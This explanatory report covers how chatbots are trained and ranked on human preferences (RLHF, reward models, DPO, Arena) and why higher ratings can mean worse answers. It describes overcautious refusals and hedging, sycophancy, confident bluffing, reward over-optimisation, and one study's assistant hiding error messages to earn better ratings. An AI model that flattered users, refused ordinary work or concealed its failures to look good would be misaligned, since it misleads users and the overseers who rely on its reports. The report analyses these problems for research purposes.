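# Why chatbots trained on human ratings can fail to give users what they want

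## How chatbots are trained and ranked on people's preferences

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. At this stage it may well follow a question with another question or a joke instead of an answer, because the web text it learned from does the same. Developers then train the model further on human judgements. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people pick. Some websites also let members of the public make similar comparisons, and rank finished chatbots by their votes.

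The method works very well when judged by people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The people hired as judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size without this training. But the answer people prefer is not always the one the person asking needed. The usual complaints are that chatbots trained this way dodge questions, sound more certain than they should, pad their answers and flatter users.

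### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

Suppose a job applicant types, "My cover letter is two pages long. I think the detail makes it stronger. Should I send it as it is?" The developer samples two answers from the model, which differ because sampling involves chance. Answer A recommends cutting the letter to one page. Answer B praises the detail and recommends sending it. A rater (anyone whose judgement of a chatbot's answers helps to train or rank it) reads both and picks one, which is called a pairwise comparison. OpenAI's raters produced comparisons faster by putting four to nine answers in order at a time. Ordering nine answers gives 36 pairs.

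No team of raters could read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Its training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

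If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. For every recorded pick, the training procedure penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave the rater's choice. If answer A led by 1 and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the procedure adjusts the scores more. After many thousands of picks, the reward model can score answers that no human has read. OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of the raters it was trained on 72% of the time, and those of other raters 70% of the time. This is close to the best one could expect, since the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

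The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A high score therefore means only that an answer was better than the alternatives, which may have been poor. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on these methods, that the chosen answer can be wrong as long as the rejected one was worse. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he lists many things that a reward model combines into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and even the design of the voting screen.

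In the last step the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is the best-known form of preference optimisation, the general name for training a chatbot to give answers that raters, or a reward model in their place, score highly. Developers do not let the chatbot chase the score freely. For each answer, the quantity that training tries to raise is

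score − β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability under the starting model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3β from its score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those that raters compared, and without the penalty the chatbot may give the same high-scoring answer over and over. Ouyang and colleagues used it to limit over-optimisation, in which further training to raise the score stops improving the answers or makes them worse.

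Direct preference optimisation, described by Rafailov and colleagues, lets developers train the chatbot directly on the recorded picks, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the logarithm in the penalty above. According to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the method has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download.

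Developers also use AI models to make some of the comparisons. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest chatbots is unknown.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, a site that began in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena and later operated as LMArena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 the site had collected more than 82 million votes and drew over 10 million visitors a month.

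On the Chatbot Arena site, a visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation first. The choices are A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because strangers can each say which of two answers is better, even without a common marking standard.

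To get a ranking, Arena applies the Bradley-Terry formula a second time, now with one score per model instead of one per answer, and looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. The published numbers follow the style of Elo ratings in chess, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's launch post, had used directly. On an Elo-type scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

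where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. With a lead of 100 points the power of ten comes to 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger model wins about 64% of the votes that produce a winner. Leads near the top are often smaller than that. In a sample table that accompanied LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's published ranking code, the leading model stood 63 points above the one in tenth place. That works out at 59%: about four voters in ten would have picked the tenth-best model over the best.

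Arena filters and adjusts votes before it ranks models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site thins out prompts that many people repeat, which removes around 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its name. It also discards votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary, and gives less weight to pairings that came up unusually often. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. Voters in those chats tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, so the site now estimates both effects and subtracts them. Arena can treat style the same way, by giving answer length and formatting their own scores in the calculation, alongside the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) disputes that the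 site treats competing companies fairly, and these measures have not settled that argument.

Even a perfectly clean ranking would not show whether voters were satisfied. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change over that period. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Across the whole site, they estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average one from May 2023, but voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). The models had improved, and voters had come to expect more. So although a model's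 rise in the ranking is good evidence that people prefer it to its rivals, it is weak evidence that they are getting what they want.

### Who the raters are

Most of the human judgements behind popular chatbots come from paid annotators, whom developers or their contractors hire to compare answers under written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. Annotators see several answers and a long document about what counts as good, but they usually don't know why the user needs an answer. In the cover-letter case, somebody who has never seen the letter and does not know the job has to guess what the applicant meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this guess could differ from what the user intended, and that the annotators could not see where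 an answer would be used. The annotator also has no personal stake in the letter, but does have paid work that depends on comparing answers by the employer's standards.

Arena voters write their own prompts, so they know what the prompts were for. They get no marking instructions and see two answers without the makers' names. The stakes vary more than for any other group. Some visitors bring a real problem, and others type a riddle to see which model gets it wrong. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues published, which suggests that many people vote on a first reading, before trying anything out.

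Ratings also come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Usually they see one answer with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beneath it. Sometimes they are shown two answers and asked which is better. Lambert reproduces such a pair from ChatGPT in which the answers are nearly the same, which illustrates how noisy these choices can be. These users know their own situation better than any annotator could, and they have the most to lose from a bad answer. But they rate answers only when they feel like it, generally with nothing to compare the answer against, and often before they know whether the advice was right. Some companies train chatbots on these ratings, while others only use them to compare versions of a product.

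Lambert mentions a doubt about having users rate the answers to their own prompts. He credits it to John Schulman, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, who pointed out that the person who wrote the prompt is also the one a flattering answer flatters. Users know what they needed, but flattery may sway them more easily than it would an outside annotator, who may not know what the user needed.

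### Four things a user can want

"What users want" can mean at least four things, and the applicant with the long letter may want all of them.

A job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter may want four things from the answer. He wants to enjoy reading it (liking) and to get a letter that is fit to send (task success). He also wants an answer he would approve of if he had more time and better information, for instance after a recruiter had told him how long she spends on each letter (approval on reflection). Finally, he wants the answer to help him get the interview or write the next letter well on his own (later benefit).

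A response can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Praise for the user's letter may please him but do nothing else for him. A chatbot that rewrites the whole letter for him scores well on liking and task success, but may leave him no better at writing. A curt instruction to cut a page could annoy him today, yet he might fully approve of it next week. Approval and benefit can also differ, since people sometimes stand by advice that turned out badly for them.

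Economists and philosophers had already made similar distinctions. Lambert's lecture cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their preferences. The applicant may enjoy compliments but wish he were the sort of person who preferred criticism. Ouyang and colleagues adopt a finer division from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by people's choices), ideal preferences, interests and values. They say that, for simplicity, they trained InstructGPT to follow the user's intention as the annotators inferred it.

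An on-the-spot rating most directly measures how much the rater likes the answer. It also gives information about the other three, to the extent that the rater can foresee them. A programmer who runs the code before voting is reporting on task success, and an experienced recruiter could judge the letter advice fairly well at a glance. When raters cannot foresee the result, researchers need an outcome measure, which records what the answer did for the user: whether the task succeeded, what the user learned, or what the user later decided.

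### Evasive, blunt and sycophantic replies

A two-page cover letter is too long for most jobs, though academic posts are a common exception. This report refers throughout to three bad or risky ways of answering the applicant.

An evasive reply avoids the substance of a question by refusing, deflecting or hedging without need. An applicant who asks how long a cover letter should be might be told, "There is no single right length for a cover letter. It depends on many factors, and you may wish to consult a careers adviser." This reply is defensible but doesn't help the applicant decide. Ouyang and colleagues reported a real case, in which they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would very probably explode, but InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result, then discussed the cannonball's size,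 weight and density. The researchers suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

A blunt reply is direct and leaves out caveats, softening language and clarifying questions, such as "No. Cut it to one page" in answer to a question about the length of a CV. That advice is probably right here, but it is probably wrong if the job is a university lectureship, and the reply would read the same in both cases. Bluntness describes the manner of a reply, not whether the evidence justifies its confidence.

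Sycophancy is agreement or praise beyond what the facts warrant. One example is the reply "You're right, the detail really makes it stand out. Send it!", which repeats the opinion the applicant gave in his question. A sycophantic reply can also be blunt ("It's perfect. Send it."), and an evasive reply can open with a compliment.

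## Why a higher rating can mean a worse answer

Raters do not reliably mark down evasive, blunt or sycophantic replies, because a rating measures several things at once. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is a simple sum:

rating = usefulness + style + noise

Usefulness is how much the answer helps the person who asked. Style is anything the rater notices at a glance and likes for its own sake, such as length, tidy formatting, a confident tone or a compliment. Noise comes from the rater's mood, haste or misclicks. The table shows three answers to the applicant with the two-page cover letter; both the answers and their marks are invented.

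| Answer | Usefulness | Style | Noise | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut it to one page and keep only what the job advert asks for." | 6 | 1 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| A long set of bullet points about cover letters, with the advice to cut near the end | 4 | 4 | +0.5 | 8.5 |
| "It depends on many factors." | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

These ratings correctly put the useless answer last, but they go wrong at the top, where two decent answers differ more in style than in usefulness. Averaging the scores of a hundred raters would remove the noise, but the answer with bullet points would still win by 8 to 7 because the raters share a taste for that style.

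Overstating every answer's rating by the same amount is harmless, because the best answer still comes first (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a harmful error. A chatbot gives one of two ordinary answers 98% of the time and a third, rare answer 2% of the time. The ordinary answers have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the rare one has a true quality of 0.4. The score puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature, and the rare answer has enough of that feature to score highest. A developer who checked only the ordinary answers would find nothing wrong, because the better one also scores higher, but training on the score would make the worst answer more common.

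Random error alone does not have this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the case in which usefulness and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of rating then brings, on average,

variance of usefulness / (variance of usefulness + variance of error)

points of usefulness. If the two vary equally, an answer rated 4 points above average is only 2 points more useful than average. That is disappointing, but the higher-rated answer is still the better bet. For a higher rating to mean a worse answer, style has to come at the expense of usefulness, as when bullet points bury the advice, or the link between rating and usefulness has to break down for unusual answers.

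### How the same scoring can reward evasive and blunt replies

The same way of scoring answers can lead a chatbot both to dodge questions and to claim to know more than it does, though these seem like opposite faults. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

A chatbot can attempt an answer or give a non-answer. An attempt is right with probability *p*. The rater gives +1 to a right answer, and also to a wrong one if the error goes unnoticed. The rater notices an error with probability *d* and then gives −*L*. The expected score of an attempt is

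*p* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *d*) − *dL*]

For the user, a right answer is worth +1, a wrong one −1 (whether or not the rater noticed) and a non-answer 0.

In case A, the chatbot is right 70% of the time, and raters notice 90% of errors and punish them heavily (*L* = 4). An attempt has an expected score of 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.1 − 3.6) = −0.35. A non-answer scores 0, so training favours the evasive reply, even though an attempt would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the user.

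In case B, the chatbot is right only 40% of the time, and raters notice just 20% of its errors and penalise them mildly (*L* = 1). A confident attempt has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.76. If raters give 0.3 to an honest "I am not sure", the confident attempt has a much higher expected score, even though it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the user, who would have been better off with the admission.

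In each case, the expected score simplifies to 1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*(1 + *L*), while the value to the user is 1 − 2(1 − *p*). The two agree when *d*(1 + *L*) equals 2, so a rater who catches every error should deduct 1 for each, and a rater who catches half of them should deduct 3 for each one caught. In case A, *d*(1 + *L*) is 4.5, which makes attempts look too risky, and in case B it is 0.4, which makes them look too safe.

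No single penalty can be right for every question, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. If *L* is 3 in both cases and the other numbers stay the same, an attempt scores −0.08 in case A and 0.52 in case B. The chatbot would learn to avoid answering questions where raters easily spot mistakes, and to bluff on questions where they rarely do.

Whether the chatbot should attempt an answer in case A depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer counts as −4 for the user instead of −1, as it might for a question about the dose of a medicine, an attempt has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and the chatbot is right to decline.

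*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An attempt with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" however small *p* is. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

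Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no error message may assume the installation worked, so hiding a failure earns a better rating than showing it. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF produces the behaviour that looks best to the rater. When that differs from the behaviour that is actually best, the assistant makes its work look better than it is, gives up some real value to make a good impression, or both.

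In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small model with a reward for legal citations, legal jargon and length. The reward did not depend on answering the question, so they argue that a model loses nothing by never committing to an answer. After training, the share of replies with a proper yes or no fell from 90% to 11%. But the replies had also grown until they hit a length limit, which cut off the line where the answer belonged. It is therefore unclear whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of room.

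### What happens when training pushes too hard

Preference optimisation searches through far more answers than the few in the examples so far, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find answers that the reward model overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the problem at OpenAI in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the researchers used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Then they optimised a chatbot to score highly on the smaller models. They did this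 either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-*n*, in which the chatbot generates *n* answers and the one the smaller model scores highest is kept.

The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

best-of-*n*: true score = *x*(*a* − *bx*)

reinforcement learning: true score = *x*(*a* − *b* log *x*)

Here *x* measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot from its starting point, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-*n* formula, the true score peaks at *x* = *a*/(2*b*), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. The researchers chose this formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

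Independent bell-curve noise cannot explain the fall in quality, because answers with higher scores would then still be better on average. Gao and colleagues mainly blame unusual answers. Suppose the longer answer was better in every original comparison. The reward model learns that longer is better, and training then produces answers much longer than any the raters saw, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where chatbots wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

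Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping the training early. It brought no measurable gain in true score at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work has found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for direct preference optimisation and similar methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for training on rubrics, or checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used in training climbed to 72%. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work in which an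 imperfect score could also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters, prompts from Arena users and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%.

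Developers can also train a new reward model now and then on fresh judgements of the chatbot's latest answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

All these experiments need a stand-in for the truth. Gao's and Aouad's used another reward model, so they measured how far a reward model departs from the one it imitates. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any gap between the raters' choices and what people want. More comparisons do not close that gap, because if raters prefer the bullet points to the short advice, even a perfect reward model will score the bullet points higher.

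### Objective mismatch

Developers test how well the reward model predicts raters' choices, watch the chatbot's score rise during training, and then run the finished chatbot through benchmarks or comparisons with rivals. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argues that developers too readily assume that success on one of these checks means success on the next, a problem it calls objective mismatch.

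Some researchers trace the gap between ratings and answer quality to three habits. Developers treat a rising score as proof that the chatbot is improving, rely on tests that cover only some of the ways people will use it, and assume that a reward model which predicts raters' choices well is also a good target for training. This last assumption is doubtful because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those that raters compared, and training can lead the chatbot to produce different kinds of answers.

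Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. One paper cites this example, along with ChatGPT's wordiness, hedging, self-doubt and refusals. It argues that reward models score phrases that do nothing for the user, such as safety warnings, too highly, and that training then leads the chatbot to use them more. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

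Direct preference optimisation uses a single model as both the chatbot and the reward model, which removes one place where mismatch can arise. Developers still have to choose which comparisons to collect and how to test the result, and Lambert and Calandra think both choices can introduce mismatch.

### Averaging over people who differ

People want different things, yet a reward model gives each answer a single score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the model describes a "mythical user" whose tastes best fit everyone's choices. Satisfying this user may not be the best way to satisfy real people, even on average.

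A vote records which answer someone prefers but gives little information about how much the choice matters to them. Suppose a fifth of the people asking about cover letters are applying for university posts, where longer letters are common. Answer A explains this exception, while answer B leaves it out and is slightly quicker to read. Beyond the basic advice that both contain, A is worth 1 to the university applicants and nothing to the others, while B is worth 0.1 to the others and nothing to the university applicants.

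If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by 5, the academics pick A 99% of the time and the others pick B 62% of the time. Each answer then gets almost exactly half the votes, even though A is worth 0.20 to the average user and B only 0.08. If the academics were 19% of users instead of 20%, B would win the vote.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method actually delivers, in the worst case. They write *β* for the multiplier that was 5 in the example (a different quantity from the training penalty *β* in the previous section). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

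(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

With *β* at 5 this is about 2.5, the same ratio as in the example. The limit holds even with infinitely many votes of the same kind, because the votes don't record how much people care.

They also found that RLHF can do much worse than this limit. When training has to keep the chatbot close to its starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always meets the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, instead of giving every answer a score. The analysis also applies to Arena, because its ranking fits one set of scores to the votes of many different people. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

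The result for RLHF looks less alarming in light of a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. It shows that the exponential loss arises when the answers people compared differ greatly from those the chatbot gave before this training. If the two sets have the same distribution, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has a distortion that grows only in proportion to *β*, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do. If they differ, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Gölz and colleagues had pointed out that their bad case relied on such a difference and had left the matched case open, so the reply fills a gap more than it overturns the original. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. A developer who collects comparisons on its own model's answers should be fairly safe from the exponential loss, but one who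 reuses comparisons of other models' answers may not be. Both still face the smaller loss that arises because votes do not show how much people care.

The_way raters are asked to compare answers also affects which answer scores highest. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which raters choose among one short answer from an older model and three similar, fuller answers from a newer one. If 70% of raters want a fuller answer and split their votes evenly, each fuller answer gets about 23% and the short one gets 30%. The standard formula treats the four answers as unrelated, so it gives the short one the highest score, although most raters like it least. Xu and colleagues say this flaw is not pronounced when raters compare two answers at a time, which is the usual method, so the example is mainly a warning to developers who want to try other formats.

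### Choosing something without really wanting it

Even one person's choices can give a false picture of what that person wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. A well-meaning host cannot tell these cases apart by watching what people eat.

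They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and they treat the thoughtful side's wishes as what the person really wants. After each item, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay.

Suppose the thoughtful side wants five items on average, each worth 2, and viewing any item takes time worth 1. If *p* is 0.5, the person also watches one unwanted item on average, for a total of six, and the net benefit is 10 − 6 = 4. If the platform finds more gripping material and *p* rises to 0.8, the average visit grows to nine items but the benefit shrinks to 1. At 0.9, the average visit would last 14 items and leave the person worse off by 4, so a user who foresaw this would stop visiting. Until then, the platform would have seen visits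 getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm comes from treating whatever people do as what they want, not from greed.

Their model is about feeds, and comparing two answers is more deliberate than scrolling. Still, many raters choose after one quick reading. Praise and confidence impress them immediately, but a caveat may not prove useful until weeks later. *RLHS* (2025) describes a related problem in which people who rate advice before acting on it are rating their own forecast of how things will turn out, and the advice itself can make that forecast too optimistic. It proposes simulating the consequences before collecting the rating.

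### How large the gap is

We can't tell from these arguments how much ratings differ from users' needs in practice. That depends on quantities that have to be measured, such as how much weight raters give to style and how many errors they miss. In the model of evasive and blunt replies, small changes in the invented numbers can make either fault disappear. If raters in case A deducted about 1.2 for each error they noticed, instead of 4, their scores would match the value to the user almost exactly.

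Worst-case results are a poor guide to typical ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculated distortion from people's real ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. With Nash learning, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, meaning that the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more satisfaction. A method that accounted for people's groups reduced this to 1.08. These losses are modest, but coffee is an easy case because the drinkers had tasted what they were rating, whereas people often rate a chatbot's advice before trying it.

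## What raters reward: evidence from preference datasets

Some developers and research groups publish the comparisons they collect, each with the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice. Researchers can search these records for features that preferred answers tend to share. The results give a rough idea of how much weight raters put on formatting, caution and confidence.

### How to find out which features win

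The simplest method is to pick a feature, such as length, and check whether raters more often prefer answers with more of it, but this only tests features that researchers already suspect matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a method that finds the features from the data instead. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

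The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then subtracts answer B's list from answer A's. In the cover-letter example, both answers are about cover letters, so much of what they share cancels out. The remainder reflects their differences: one recommends cutting a page and the other praises the detail.

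People can't easily interpret a list of 1,536 differences, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the list from a few features. It learns 32 features for each dataset but can use only about four for a typical pair, which makes each feature more likely to represent one recognisable difference. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does.

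To name each feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask for a short description of the difference, such as "refuses user's request". Another model then uses only this description to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers discard the feature if these judgements match its values no better than chance.

Finally, they test whether each feature predicts the rater's choice, using a logistic regression:

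P(rater prefers A) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

Here *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the two answers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the recorded choices. Without the γℓ term, the estimated effect of a feature that is common in long answers could include the effect of length.

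The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how often answer A wins when it has more of the feature minus how often it wins when B has more, with the difference in length held constant. They assign the labels A and B at random, so a change of −31 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time.

The method explains some datasets much better than others. When predicting voters' choices in Arena, a short list of features achieved 93% of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the figure was only 30%. Some annotators in a third dataset, Community Alignment, explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for features chosen at random.

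### What wins in different datasets

The table gives some of the results that Movva and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Whose choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to the site | Refuses the request | −31 |
| | | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 |
| | | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
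| | | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| | | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Annotators, often on controversial topics | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| | | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| | | Asserts a definitive opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Users voting on other people's comments | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
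| Community Alignment | Annotators | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
| | | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

In almost every preference dataset, raters tend to reject evasive replies. This helps users, but the same choices often favour blunt replies too. In HH-RLHF, raters favour replies that give advice straight away, even though users sometimes need a clarifying question first. For example, an applicant with a two-page cover letter would get better advice from a chatbot that first asked whether the job was at a university.

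One of the two 14-point penalties in HH-RLHF favours bluntness and the other favours refusal. A sensible rater could easily produce both by wanting direct help with ordinary questions and a refusal of dangerous ones. But a reward model has to work out this rule from the choices alone, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn the cruder rule of never expressing uncertainty.

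PRISM's annotators seem to have wanted balanced answers that still had some substance. They marked answers down for declining to take a position and, less heavily, for taking a definite one. A neutral tone without partisan language gained 9 points, while expressing uncertainty instead of answering lost 10.

Reddit users wrote the answers as well as judging them, so the preference for unhedged answers is not limited to text written by chatbots. But jokes and slang also do well on the forum, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser.

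A strong effect in preference data can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the pairs and found that these answers tended to bring up sustainability where it was irrelevant. For example, when one person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. The annotators were probably objecting to the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to give answers about sustainability lower scores even when a user wants to know about it.

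Averages also hide disagreement among raters. Prose has the largest penalty in Community Alignment, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. A chatbot trained on the average would give these people lists.

Raters can only choose between the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions but generated the answers differently. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers varied in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values, so the answers varied more in what they recommended. If every answer in a dataset sounds equally confident, the votes can't show whether raters would have preferred more caution.

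### Why mixing datasets can send conflicting signals

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one chatbot. Movva and colleagues tested whether raters in different datasets want the same things by having a language model look for the same set of features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning in Arena and on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, the feature PRISM's annotators disliked most.

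The conflict matters more for refusals. As a rough illustration, suppose that a developer combines comparisons on dangerous requests from Arena and HH-RLHF, and that the changes in the table apply to all of them. A refusal would win about 35% of the Arena comparisons and 57% of the HH-RLHF ones. In an equal mixture it would win 46%, so the reward model would score refusing and complying almost equally. Refusals would win most comparisons only if HH-RLHF supplied more than about 70% of the pairs.

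Because people write their prompts differently in the two datasets, the reward model could also learn to favour refusal when a request resembles those in HH-RLHF and compliance when it resembles those in Arena. Either way, the chatbot's policy on dangerous requests would depend on how the data happened to be collected, unless the developer checked for the conflict and decided what the policy should be.

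### Formatting, length and confidence

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a fixed list of 40 traits. For every pair of answers, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks the one that shows more of a trait, or neither. The researchers then compare its picks with the raters' choices and calculate

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two sets of choices agree beyond chance. Here it equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is how often the rater chose the same answer as the model. It is −1 when they always disagree, 0 when they agree half the time, and 1 when they always agree.

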